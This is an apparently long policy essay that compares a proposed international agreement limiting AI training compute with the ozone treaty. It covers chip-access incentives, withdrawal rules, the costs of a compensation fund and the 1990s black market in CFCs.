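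Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would certify countries that regulate advanced AI properly, and only certified countries could buy large quantities of the best chips. A country that failed could try again after improving its rules. Belfield says active participation by the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be enough. He expects critics to compare the system to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many countries resent for allowing only some countries to have nuclear weapons.

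Both plans would require much less of a new member than the 2025 draft would. Companies could go on training advanced models under supervision, so joining might cost a middle power little more than a competent regulator, and access to chips could outweigh that cost without any cash payment. Governments that want a complete halt would find both plans too weak. But as a way to build membership, the plans resemble the early ozone treaty, which started with rules that most countries could accept.

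### China's own chips

All these plans rely on outsiders being unable to get chips elsewhere, and China is the country most likely to change that. In September 2024 Belfield thought Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". O'Keefe wrote the same year that if China built an independent chip industry, his plan would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". In 2025 Scher and colleagues described an emerging Chinese supply chain that already produced some notable AI chips, though MIRI says progress is slow because modern chips are complex.

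China could exceed the draft's limits without matching Nvidia. Scher and colleagues give Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as an example of a cluster that would need monitoring. It links 384 of Huawei's own chips and has roughly the capacity of 300 H100s. At full speed it could perform 10^24 operations, the draft's ceiling, in about 39 days. A competitive frontier model needs far more compute than that, so a shortage of foreign chips can still slow Chinese companies down, but it can't force China to obey a limit as low as the draft's.

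The threat is also weak because the United States has already partly carried it out. Its export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, so China has less to lose by staying out. Access to those chips might work better as a reward. Belfield points out that his proposed agreement would at least let China regain access by accepting checks.

If China stayed outside, it could also sell chips to other outsiders, as India once exported CFCs to other developing countries. It might not sell many while its own companies are short of them, but even the prospect would make a chip ban less frightening to a Gulf state. If China joined, outsiders would have almost nowhere to buy chips, and MIRI says it would be "virtually impossible" for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. China's membership therefore matters both because of its own AI companies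 and because it affects how much pressure the agreement can put on other countries.

### Was ozone an unusually easy problem?

Some people doubt that the ozone treaty offers many lessons for AI. In a discussion Dlal started on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called the ozone case "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with a concentrated industry, few plants and easy substitutes. Someone replied that AI is also heavily concentrated, and that governments could fairly easily pause the handful of leading companies, which are in one country.

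The point about substitutes is largely right. Chemists found replacements for most uses of CFCs, and factories could keep making refrigerators, although the switch looked harder in 1990, when estimates of India's costs differed tenfold. An AI company that wants a much more capable general model has no such substitute, though the 2025 draft makes exceptions for some specialised systems.

The reply has the better argument about the number of producers, at least for chips. About 15 companies made CFCs. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports. But the claim that all the leading AI companies are in one country no longer holds, because Chinese models are only months behind. Concentration also helps governments enforce a limit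 more than it helps them agree on one.

CFC makers could profit from the treaty. DuPont, the largest of them, came to support controls once it had substitutes to sell and was well placed to benefit from a ban. AI companies would find it harder to benefit from a halt. They would save the cost of training ever larger models and could keep selling the ones they have, but investors value them largely for what they might build next. Finke notes, however, that in early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. The industry's position could change if governments offered a slowdown that bound every competitor, though it would be much harder to persuade companies to accept a ban lasting decades.

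The most serious difference from the ozone case is military, since nobody expected refrigerants to decide a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes claims that a country with sole possession of powerful AI could upset nuclear deterrence and gain a lasting advantage, and warns that rivals might be tempted to attack first. Major powers have seldom given up a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a partial exception, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted tight limits on missile defence, which held for 30 years until the United States withdrew in 2002. Military limits are therefore possible, but nuclear arms control is a better guide to them than the ozone treaty. The ozone record is more relevant to the majority of countries, which are outside the military race.

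### Leaving with the chips

The Montreal Protocol lets a country leave with a year's notice once it has been bound by the controls for four years. No country has done so. Finke compared the exit rules of eight international arrangements, including the ozone treaties, and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. The rules mostly cover withdrawal by a single country. North Korea used such a clause in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many members don't recognise its withdrawal.

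Finke recommends that a compute agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to raise the limits. Members could then extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Before then, a country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so members could leave and resume training before the outsider caught up. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

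Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time, it would have to hand over its larger clusters and chipmaking equipment or disable them permanently, under supervision. The ozone treaty has no equivalent requirement. These rules protect the remaining members, whereas Finke's short notice protects a country that fears an outsider.

Those members would worry because a country that left the agreement with its chips could break the limit on the first day. With 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of full speed, it could perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours and 10^26 in a month. A country that left the ozone treaty after closing its CFC plants would have to rebuild them, and the damage would then accumulate over years, giving others time to respond. A country leaving a compute agreement may also have bought many of its chips from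 other members, under the presumption of approval that encouraged it to join.

A government determined to leave might refuse to give up its chips, and nobody could easily force the United States or China to do so. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that their draft does not include, such as switches that would let the two countries permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A simpler option for smaller countries is for members to give them remote use of chips housed elsewhere and cut off access on the day a country gives notice. But that would leave those countries as exposed to foreign decisions as Anthropic's overseas users were in June 2026.

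## What a compute fund would pay for and what it would cost

The 2025 draft agreement has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund. The United States and China would pay for its technical body, and Scher and colleagues leave each government to decide whether to compensate the chip owners on its territory. If other countries held out for money, as China and India did in 1990, negotiators would need a rule for what to pay. The Multilateral Fund covered the extra cost of complying with the treaty. In a compute agreement, that could include the cost of inspections, moving chips to declared sites, idle hardware and forgone AI development.

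### Inspecting and moving chips

A country that joined would have to list every large cluster, including the chips' serial numbers where available and the equipment that links them. Operators would have to admit inspectors and might have to install tamper-proof cameras and meters for power, heat and network traffic. They might also have to declare what each computing job was for, and the technical body could rerun some jobs to check.

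An auditor can check all of these costs against invoices and payrolls. Nuclear inspection gives an idea of the scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitors over 700 declared facilities and uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Two inspectors at each of 1,000 declared AI sites would cost $400 million a year, assuming $200,000 per inspector. Keeping two on duty day and night takes about ten people per site, which would raise the annual cost to $2 billion.

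Only some chips would have to move. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if their owners fitted the necessary security equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of shared facilities, but their owners would still own the chips and would use them over the internet, as cloud customers do.

Invented figures for a university with 64 H100s show how the ozone formula would apply. Transport and reinstallation cost $60,000, and the university's share of the security equipment costs $20,000. The new site charges $144,000 a year for hosting, but the university saves $90,000 a year on electricity and cooling in its old server room.

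60,000 + 20,000 + 144,000 − 90,000 = $134,000

That covers the move and one year of extra running costs, and comes to about $2,100 per chip, or 7% of what the chip cost. If the university also asked for faster chips, a reviewer would reject that part of the request, just as the Multilateral Fund refused to pay for extra capacity in refrigerator factories.

### Hardware left idle

Under the draft, most chips would stay in use, because people could keep running existing AI models. But if the technical body could not verify what a site was doing, the operator would have to shut down its chips. Clusters built for frontier training are the most likely to be shut down, since they could do the most prohibited work.

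Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,250 each. At that price, idling 100,000 H100s would leave $3.1 billion of hardware unused. That is about 70% of the $4.49 billion in grants that the Multilateral Fund has approved for ozone projects since 1991.

A stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents is no longer large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. World capacity had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. In May 2026, Josh You put it at around 20 million in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

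Chip prices have not fallen much. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a price guide updated in October 2026, lists the H100 at $27,000 to $40,000, so 100,000 of them would now cost $2.7 billion to $4 billion. Newer chips offer more computing for the money. Nvidia's B200 costs $30,000 to $50,000 and performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so it costs roughly $13,000 to $22,000 per H100-equivalent.

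| Hardware left idle | Value at the draft's 2025 price ($ billion) | Value at 2026 B200 prices ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3.1 | 1.3–2.2 |
| OpenAI's 2025 capacity, 1.7 million | 53 | 22–37 |
| World capacity in May 2026, 20 million | 625 | 260–440 |

No plausible fund could pay for everything in the last row, but a fund would not have to, because most of those chips would keep running.

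An owner could also value an idle chip by the rent it would have earned, rather than by its purchase price. At $2.82 an hour, the October 2026 rate that IntuitionLabs reports, an H100 rented all year earns about $24,700. Switching it off saves only about $500 a year in electricity, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. For 100,000 chips, the lost rent minus the electricity savings would be about $2.4 billion a year, so a claim for two years of losses would exceed what the owner paid for the hardware.

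Resale value would be a more modest measure, but people disagree about that too. Hashrate Index, a trade publication, reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 when they were scarcest and later at steep discounts. The same article suggests that AI chips keep some economic value for five to seven years or more. In a single quarter of 2025, Amazon shortened the working life it assumes for its servers while Meta lengthened its own. If a $31,250 chip loses value evenly, after three years it is worth $12,500 on a five-year life and about $17,900 on a seven-year life. For 100,000 chips, the difference is over $500 million.

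A fund could set compensation by publishing a price for each model and age of chip, much as the ozone fund set cost ceilings for each industry. The prices should date from before the negotiations, because demand for chips might collapse once governments agreed to halt large training runs. Owners would reasonably object to being paid a price that the agreement itself had lowered.

### Building data centres to be paid for them

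A promise to buy idle chips would encourage companies to buy more chips. Suppose a developer can build a 10,000-chip cluster for $313 million but expects to earn only $250 million from it, after running costs. It would normally drop the plan. But if it sees a one-in-four chance that a fund will later refund the hardware cost, the expected refund is $78 million, which turns an expected loss of $63 million into an expected gain of $15 million.

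The ozone fund dealt with this by refusing to pay to convert factories built after a cut-off date. The same rule would be easy to apply to chips. Few companies make them, they usually carry serial numbers, and manufacturers and distributors have sales records. Inspectors could therefore date most purchases without relying on the owner's paperwork.

Choosing a cut-off date is hard because the stock of chips is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. At that rate, a cut-off date one year before the agreement took effect would exclude two-thirds of the world's chips. That would save donors a lot of money, but the owners of most of the hardware would have no financial reason to cooperate. Announcing the date a year ahead would be worse, because the qualifying hardware could triple in the meantime. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the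 capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months, so even a short warning would be expensive.

The cutoff date should therefore take effect on the day governments announce it, preferably when talks begin. Owners of newer chips could still get help with moving them, since moving chips costs only a small fraction of their price and paying for it would leave the owners no profit. The draft would also let the United States and China cap the world's yearly chip production, which would limit later building but could not prevent a rush before the agreement started.

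A cut-off date also creates a small market in old chips. If the fund pays only for chips bought before 2027, someone with an eligible chip can sell it to someone who wants the compensation. To prevent this, the fund would have to pay the owner on record at the cut-off date and cancel the chip's serial number afterwards.

### AI development forgone

The largest cost of a compute limit is the value of the AI that companies would otherwise have built. Reviewers under the ozone treaty could look up how many tonnes of CFCs a factory had used in previous years, but an AI company's past spending is a poor guide to what its next model would have been worth.

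A company might plan to spend $5 billion on a new model and expect $30 billion in revenue from it, while an outside analyst expects $6 billion. Cancelling the project would lose the company $25 billion by its own forecast and $1 billion by the analyst's. An auditor could confirm the $5 billion saved but not the lost revenue, because the product was never built.

Even the savings would be hard to separate out, because companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. A claim on the fund would be much larger if it assumed that this growth would continue than if it assumed no growth.

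The Multilateral Fund did compensate CFC makers in China and India for giving up profitable production. Those companies had plants, customers and a record of sales, yet the bargaining over India still took four years. A government with no AI company could announce a national plan for one and ask for money to abandon it. Paying such a claim would repeat the mistake of the HFC-23 credits, which paid factories far more than it cost them to destroy the gas. A cut-off date for installed equipment would not exclude these claims, because a plan has no installation date.

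Governments would sign the agreement because they thought more advanced AI was too dangerous to build. If they are right, the forgone models might have done more harm than good, and it would be odd to pay companies the models' full commercial value. If they are wrong, the world loses medicines, scientific results and cheaper services as well as company profits, and no payment to AI companies would make up for that.

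The loss of research jobs is easier to price. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, many of whom could lose their work. Governments created the International Science and Technology Center in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, partly to stop them from selling their skills elsewhere. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $300,000 each to do permitted work would cost $1.5 billion a year. The United States and China would probably pay most of this themselves, since most of the researchers work there.

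### Compensating American owners

Any fund that paid for idle hardware would also have to decide whether to pay very rich companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The ozone fund paid nothing to factories owned by companies from industrial countries. Under the same rule, a compute fund would leave it to the US government to decide whether to compensate these five companies, and the fund's possible hardware bill would shrink by more than two-thirds.

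They would then look to the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the American government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues mention the clause as one way for the United States to bring chips into central facilities. The amount owed would depend largely on what the government did with the chips.

If officials seized the chips, the companies would have a strong case for compensation. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. The companies' case would be weaker if they kept their chips and only had to stop using them for large training runs. Courts usually judge such rules by their economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the kind of action the government took. In 1978 the Supreme Court weighed these factors and allowed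 New York City to block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal without paying the railway company that owned the site. If the government ordered the companies to switch the chips off entirely, the strength of their case would fall somewhere in between.

When the government does have to pay, courts normally award the property's market value but not lost business profits. American law would therefore cover much the same losses as an international fund, including the chips but not the models that companies hoped to train on them.

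### Cash, services or supervised computing power

For countries without large AI companies, compensation for idle chips would be worth little. A fund might attract them with something they want more.

| Form of payment | What it suits | Can donors stop it? | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash to governments | Inspections and moving costs | Yes, before the next instalment | Repeated demands |
| Compensation to chip owners | Idle hardware | No, once they have paid | People buy chips to be compensated |
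| Access to AI services | Hospitals, schools and businesses | Yes, almost at once | Dependence on a foreign supplier |
| Supervised computing power | Universities and local companies | Easily only if the chips are abroad | The recipient seizes the chips |
| Training | Regulators and engineers | Only future courses | People use their skills for banned work |

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides the options into sharing resources such as chips and data, access to AI systems, and the money AI makes. It warns that some sharing may be redundant, because software spreads easily and companies already sell the leading chatbots in most countries. A training halt would strengthen this objection. If the best models were already on the market, a promise of access would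 offer little that people couldn't buy. Its value would lie in a discount and a guarantee that the service would continue during a political dispute.

Supervised computing power is more valuable to a country that wants its own researchers and companies, but supplying it gives that country the capacity the agreement is meant to restrict. Under the draft's assumptions about how heavily the chips would be used, 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations in under 12 days, and 10,000 could reach it in a little over one day. A donor that shipped 10,000 chips to a new member would be relying on that government not to expel the inspectors.

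Donors could reduce the danger by keeping the chips on their own territory and giving the recipient remote access. They could also connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster links between chips than running a finished model, so a slowly linked cluster could run models for a country's hospitals but would be poor at training a large one. The recipient would have less freedom than with its own data centre and would probably ask for something else as well.

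### Instalments and repeated demands

The ozone fund pays for national plans in instalments and releases each instalment only after an audit. The same method would work for inspections, hosting fees and training, because a country needs that money every year and withholding it would hurt.

Paying in instalments would do less to prevent a serious breach. Exceeding a CFC limit by a few hundred tonnes takes months and does limited harm, so withholding the next payment is a reasonable response. But a large cluster could break the training ceiling in a small part of the year between audits. Donors could hold back the last 10% of a $313 million payment for 10,000 chips, but $31 million is unlikely to deter a government that expects a decisive military or commercial advantage. Inspectors or cameras therefore have to be at the site all the time, and instalments would mainly help to keep them there.

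Repeated demands for money would be harder to avoid than under the ozone treaty. A refrigerator factory that switches to cyclopentane normally has no reason to go back to CFCs, so the Fund can pay once. A country in a compute agreement gives up the same opportunity every year and could threaten to leave whenever its funding came up for renewal. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the limit for undeclared clusters might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, which would give every owner of a cluster between those sizes a new claim to compensation.

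The ozone fund offered a fixed sum for a whole country, in return for a promise not to ask for more. Governments would hesitate to make that promise if the United States and China could later lower the limit without their consent. One compromise would be to fix the payment for the original limits and agree in advance on an additional payment for each possible reduction. A country would then know what it would receive if the limit fell to 8, and it would gain nothing by renegotiating the whole agreement.

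### Which proposals require limits in return

Under the 2025 draft, countries could buy and keep AI chips only if they joined and accepted supervision. Scher and colleagues say countries would have an incentive to join because members could own chips without other states taking action against them. This incentive would cost donors nothing, but it mostly removes a threat that the members themselves would make. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement also reserve benefits for countries that regulate advanced AI, though neither would halt it.

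Dennis and colleagues treat conditions as one option among several. They say benefit sharing could encourage cooperation by tying access to compliance with safety rules, but they also discuss it as development aid and as a way to give poorer countries more control over technology. Someone who mainly wants to reduce poverty has little reason to exclude a country for refusing inspections. They also warn that powerful states could use benefits to coerce weaker ones. Recipients may see a condition as coercive even when the donor considers it sensible enforcement.

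*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), by AI governance researchers at the University of Oxford, takes a middle position. It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and skills, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It proposes that countries share benefits "under conditions of safety". Such conditions could cover how a country stores a model or who may use it, without requiring the country to limit its own computing power.

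In July 2025 the UN Secretary-General issued a plan to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries without requiring limits on compute. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, his report sorts countries into five levels, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop AI. It proposes a Global Fund for AI, with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion, to move a group of countries up from the lowest level over two to four years. The money would go towards skills, computing power, data and models, and payments would depend on increases in capacity.

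The UN fund would therefore put computing power into more countries, while the draft agreement would gather it into fewer sites. The conflict is smaller than it appears, because even if the fund spent its entire $3 billion on H100s at the 2025 price, it would buy 96,000, about half a percent of world capacity. Governments could place those chips in declared facilities from the start. The fund already plans to tie payments to results, so also requiring a register of chips would be administratively simple.

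It would be harder politically. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report written largely by Chinese institutions, supports a system centred on the United Nations and lists the Secretary-General's financing report among its building blocks. It also criticises export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset". A fund that offered chips but threatened to withhold them would invite the same complaint.

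Poorer countries have their own reasons to be wary. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that earlier schemes seldom made power more equal. For example, countries that supplied genetic material for medical research usually failed to receive a fair share of the resulting products. Wiaterek and Snoeij also fear that AI benefits will become another tool in the rivalry between the United States and China. The ozone fund reduced that kind of suspicion by giving recipients half the votes. The Secretary-General's proposal would put recipients' representatives on the steering committee, but the 2025 draft gives them no vote over its budget.

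### A rough bill

A first budget for a compute fund might look like this. It covers inspections worldwide, but its other items leave out the United States and China on the assumption that they would pay their own costs.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over three years ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 1,000 sites, with two inspectors each or two on duty at all times | 1.2–6.0 |
| Moving chips | 500,000 H100-equivalents at $2,100 each | 1.1 |
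| Idle hardware | 200,000 three-year-old H100s at $12,500–17,900 each | 2.5–3.6 |
| AI services and training | Same size as the proposed UN fund | 1.0–3.0 |
| Total | | 5.8–13.7 |

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents elsewhere. The budget is based on a guess that about one in seven of those would have to move and one in 18 would be switched off.

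The total is between eight and twenty times the ozone fund's budget for 2027–2029, but only about two to four months of Anthropic's recent spending on compute. Paying for these items need not be an obstacle, provided the fund doesn't also try to pay for forgone AI development.

### Governments or AI companies

The draft would fund its technical body through assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares set by a formula that the United States and China would choose. If they used the same method for a $10 billion compute fund and split the cost equally, each would owe $5 billion.

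With more donors, the formula for dividing contributions would matter as much as it did in 1990, when China and its allies wanted rich countries to pay in proportion to their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. If contributions were based on where chips have gone, the United States would pay $7.2 billion of the $10 billion and China about $1 billion. The two would pay similar amounts under the UN scale, which assigns 22% to the United States and about 20% to China. The United States would prefer the UN scale, and China could respond with its 1990 argument that countries should pay in proportion to their use.

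The alternative is to charge the AI industry. The Secretary-General's report suggests that large technology companies voluntarily give 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. At those rates, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion to $10 trillion in transactions, and any company could stop giving. A compulsory levy would be more reliable. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI computing infrastructure, according to You. A 1% levy on $300 billion would raise $3 billion a year, enough to cover the lower estimate for the fund in two years. Governments could collect it from the few companies that sell the chips.

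Most of the money would come from American companies, though, and the US government has threatened tariffs over much smaller taxes on them. A levy would also bring in less once the agreement took effect, because companies that could not train larger models would buy fewer chips. This problem is even worse for the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to share extremely large future profits, because a halt would probably prevent those profits.

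Governments could start a levy during negotiations and save the proceeds for one-off costs such as moving clusters and buying idle chips. Inspections need assessed contributions, because inspections must continue even in a year when nobody buys a new chip.

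## How the black market in CFCs arose

The Multilateral Fund helped developing countries replace equipment that used CFCs. Rich countries had to give up the chemicals sooner, but nobody paid their drivers to replace the air conditioners in their cars, and by the mid-1990s garages were filling many of them with smuggled gas. Brack and Hayman argue in *International Environmental Crime* (2002) that the treaty's negotiators could have foreseen this and, if they had, would have written the agreement slightly differently.

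### Old machines and a rising tax

An air conditioner built for CFC-12, known in America as Freon, can't use the replacement gas without alterations. American carmakers had switched to a substitute by 1994, but about 80 million older cars were still on the road and needed a refill every two or three years. McGrory (1995), in *Smugglers Find Big Profits in Soon-to-Be Banned Freon*, put the cost of converting one at $200 to $600. Sheff's 1997 magazine report, *The Chilling Effect*, said it could reach $1,000. Many owners preferred to pay for another refill, even at $100 or $200, rather than spend that much on an ageing car. Brack and Hayman point out that the substitutes themselves were often cheaper than CFCs, and that the cost of adapting or replacing machinery kept up demand for illegal gas.

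The US government tried to speed up the switch away from CFCs by taxing new ones from 1990. The tax on CFC-12 began at $1.37 a pound and reached $5.35 in 1995. It then rose by 45 cents a year under 26 USC 4681. In 1995 a 30-pound cylinder sold legally for about $250, of which $160.50 was tax. A dealer who evaded the tax could charge the legal price and keep the $160.50.

Smuggling started before any rich country had banned production. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, reports that two men who falsified import papers for CFC-12 between 1992 and 1994 pleaded guilty.

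### The production bans

The European Union stopped most CFC production at the start of 1995, and the United States followed a year later. Neither banned the use of existing CFCs, and American dealers could keep selling their stockpiles. A garage with CFC-12 on its shelves was not obviously breaking the law, which made smuggled gas easy to sell.

Smugglers also had a plentiful supply. Russia missed its phase-out deadline, and China and India could legally produce CFCs until 2010. Chinese output rose from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023).

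Alan Kromsteadt, of AAA Air Conditioning and Radiator in Miami, told McGrory that a 30-pound cylinder cost $265 in November 1995, up from $19.95 a few years earlier. Chatterjee (1997) reported in *Customs Agents Crack Down On Freon Vendors* that by February 1997 the American price was about $500, while a cylinder abroad typically cost less than $35. The tax made up about 60% of the 1995 price but, at $187.50 a cylinder, less than 40% of the 1997 price. Before the ban, the tax had created most of the smuggler's margin, but afterwards scarcity mattered more.

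### What a container was worth

A smuggler's expected profit on each pound was:

profit = sale price − purchase price − transport − (chance of being caught × penalty)

A 1995 shipment gives a realistic size for the example. Two Texas men admitted helping to bring in 1,200 thirty-pound cylinders of CFCs from Russia, 36,000 pounds (18 US tons) in all. The cylinders were supposedly bound for Mexico but ended up on Long Island. The EPA's *Two Texas Men Admit to CFC Smuggling* (1998) valued the gas at $720,000, or $20 a pound. At the price McGrory found in Miami in 1995, it would have sold for only $318,000, so official "street values" may be too high.

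Prices were higher after the ban. In early 1997 smugglers paid as little as $2 a pound for CFCs and sold them for up to ten times as much, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*. The Minnesota Daily reported black-market prices of $13 to $20.

Any estimate of a smuggler's chance of being caught is rough. Federal agencies had seized 1.5 million pounds of CFCs since 1994, and officials thought smugglers had brought in at least 20 million pounds in 1996 alone. If smugglers brought in that much in each of the three years, the agencies caught about 2.5% of it.

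The penalty figure comes from the EPA's *Ozone-Depleting Substances on the Black Market*, which describes a Florida company that illegally imported over 8 million pounds of CFCs. The company and its president faced about $81 million in fines, forfeited assets and possible back taxes, or roughly $10 a pound. A smuggler whose cargo is seized also loses the sale. The transport cost of 50 cents a pound is an assumption.

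| One 36,000-pound container | Sold at $20 a pound ($) | Sold at $13 a pound ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 720,000 | 468,000 |
| Purchase at $2 a pound | −72,000 | −72,000 |
| Transport at 50 cents a pound | −18,000 | −18,000 |
| 2.5% chance of losing the sale and paying $10 a pound | −27,000 | −20,700 |
| Expected profit | 603,000 | 357,300 |

The profit is $16.75 a pound at a price of $20 and about $9.90 at a price of $13. With these penalties, customs officers would have had to catch 58% of containers to eliminate the profit at the higher price, and 46% at the lower one.

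Repeated shipments raised a smuggler's overall risk of being caught. If each container had an independent 2.5% chance of being discovered, a smuggler who sent 27 would have about an even chance of losing at least one. By then the expected profit at $20 a pound would be about $16 million. The formula leaves out prison, which may have worried smugglers more than the fines.

### False papers and the exemptions behind them

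Most large shipments went through ordinary ports with false papers, and each type of false declaration took advantage of something the law still allowed.

| Method | What the papers claimed | Exemption it exploited |
|---|---|---|
| False label | The cylinders held a substitute such as HCFC-22 | Companies could still trade substitutes |
| False recycling | The CFCs came from old equipment | Limits on new CFCs did not apply to recycled ones |
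| False re-export | The cargo was on its way to a developing country | Goods in transit were untaxed, and developing countries could still import CFCs |

False labels worked because the gases have no colour or smell at room temperature, so an officer needs a chemical test to tell them apart.

Governments had exempted recycled CFCs because reusing old gas reduces the need for new production and gives owners a reason not to release it into the air. The United States lifted its import quota on used CFCs in January 1994. But a recycled CFC is the same chemical as a new one, and some traders slightly contaminated new gas to pass it off as used. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British company to import 2,000 tonnes of recycled CFCs from Russia. The Environmental Investigation Agency calls that amount "unfeasibly large", because Russia was still making new CFCs and offered no incentive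 to recover old ones.

False re-export claims could be just as implausible. Irma Henneberg, who managed shipping companies in Florida, filed 34 false manifests for about 4,000 tons of CFC-12, giving the destination as Curaçao. That amounted to about 55 pounds for each of the Caribbean island's 145,000 residents.

Companies also got round import quotas by falsely claiming to have re-exported CFCs. The Justice Department's *Miami Federal Grand Jury Indicts Four* (1996) describes charges that a Miami company, Refrigeration USA, imported more than 4,000 tons and told the EPA it had re-exported them. Prosecutors put the unpaid tax at over $22 million.

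European factories could also keep making CFCs for developing countries, and some of that gas never left Europe. Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* reports that CFCs appeared on the Spanish market in non-refillable bottles meant only for export. Brack and Hayman think smugglers were less likely to divert CFCs from exempt uses such as feedstock. Small-time smugglers often used no false papers. Border police, for example, caught a father and son wading across the Rio Grande with two cases each.

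### Miami and the comparison with cocaine

Miami's port handles much of the trade with Latin America and the Caribbean, so refrigerant bound for those places attracted little attention. Chatterjee describes containers that arrived in Miami tagged for rail transport to New York, where ships were supposed to take them abroad. Many went to warehouses in Miami instead, and dealers sold the gas to local repair shops.

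The chemical industry noticed the effect of smuggling on prices. In 1994 DuPont, the largest American producer, saw CFCs selling for less than it believed they cost to make. It later decided not to produce its full quota for 1995. An industry representative estimated that smugglers were supplying 90% of the southern Florida market.

In January 1995 a Miami grand jury indicted two people for smuggling 100 tons of CFC-12, enough to fill between five and six containers like the one in the example. The Justice Department's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* (1995) calls the case the first known of its kind under the Clean Air Act. Henneberg's shipments continued until March.

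The best-known claim about this trade is that CFCs were second only to cocaine among contraband entering Miami. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Miami vice* repeats it, as do Brack and Hayman. The earliest version in these accounts comes from Thomas Watts-FitzGerald, the federal prosecutor in charge of the Miami cases. He told McGrory in November 1995 that CFC-12 was "second only to the drug trade" in South Florida. In 1997 he told Sheff that he was comparing the dollar value of intercepted goods.

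His claim was therefore about drugs in general, and about what officers had caught, not everything that came in. CFCs could also have ranked second while being far behind drugs. All the CFCs that federal agencies had seized nationwide by January 1997 were worth at most $18 million. A prosecutor seeking attention for an unfamiliar crime also had reason to choose a striking comparison. The comparison is good evidence that officials took CFC smuggling seriously, but it is little help in estimating the size of the trade.

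### Europe

European authorities were slower to investigate. The clearest early sign of smuggling was low prices. Traders had expected CFCs to become expensive once production stopped in January 1995, but Schoon (1995), in *Customs inquiry into secret trade in CFCs*, found that British prices had stayed flat or risen only slowly. Only R502, a refrigerant that Russia did not make, rose quickly in price. If large stockpiles alone had kept prices low, R502 should probably have stayed cheap too, unless companies had stored less of it.

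Trade statistics supported this. The European Commission had allowed Britain to import 500 tonnes of CFCs from Russia in 1995, but recorded imports reached 3,800 tonnes in the first six months.

China later replaced Russia as the main source. The German company Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons from China over three years. Shipping papers listed the chemicals as R-227, a legal replacement, and Taifun told buyers that they were recycled gas from German military stocks. CFC-12 cost about $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in Europe as recycled material. The markup was bigger than in the American example, although Europe had no equivalent of the US tax.

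### How big was the trade?

Nobody could count the smuggled cylinders, so every estimate depends on indirect evidence or on the judgement of people in the business.

| Place and period | Tonnes | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1994–95 | 7,500–15,000 | US authorities |
| United States, a year, as of 1995 | 18,000 | Industry and government jointly |
| United States, 1996 | At least 9,000 | US officials |
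| Europe, 1995 | 8,000 | The Dehon Group, a refrigerant supplier |
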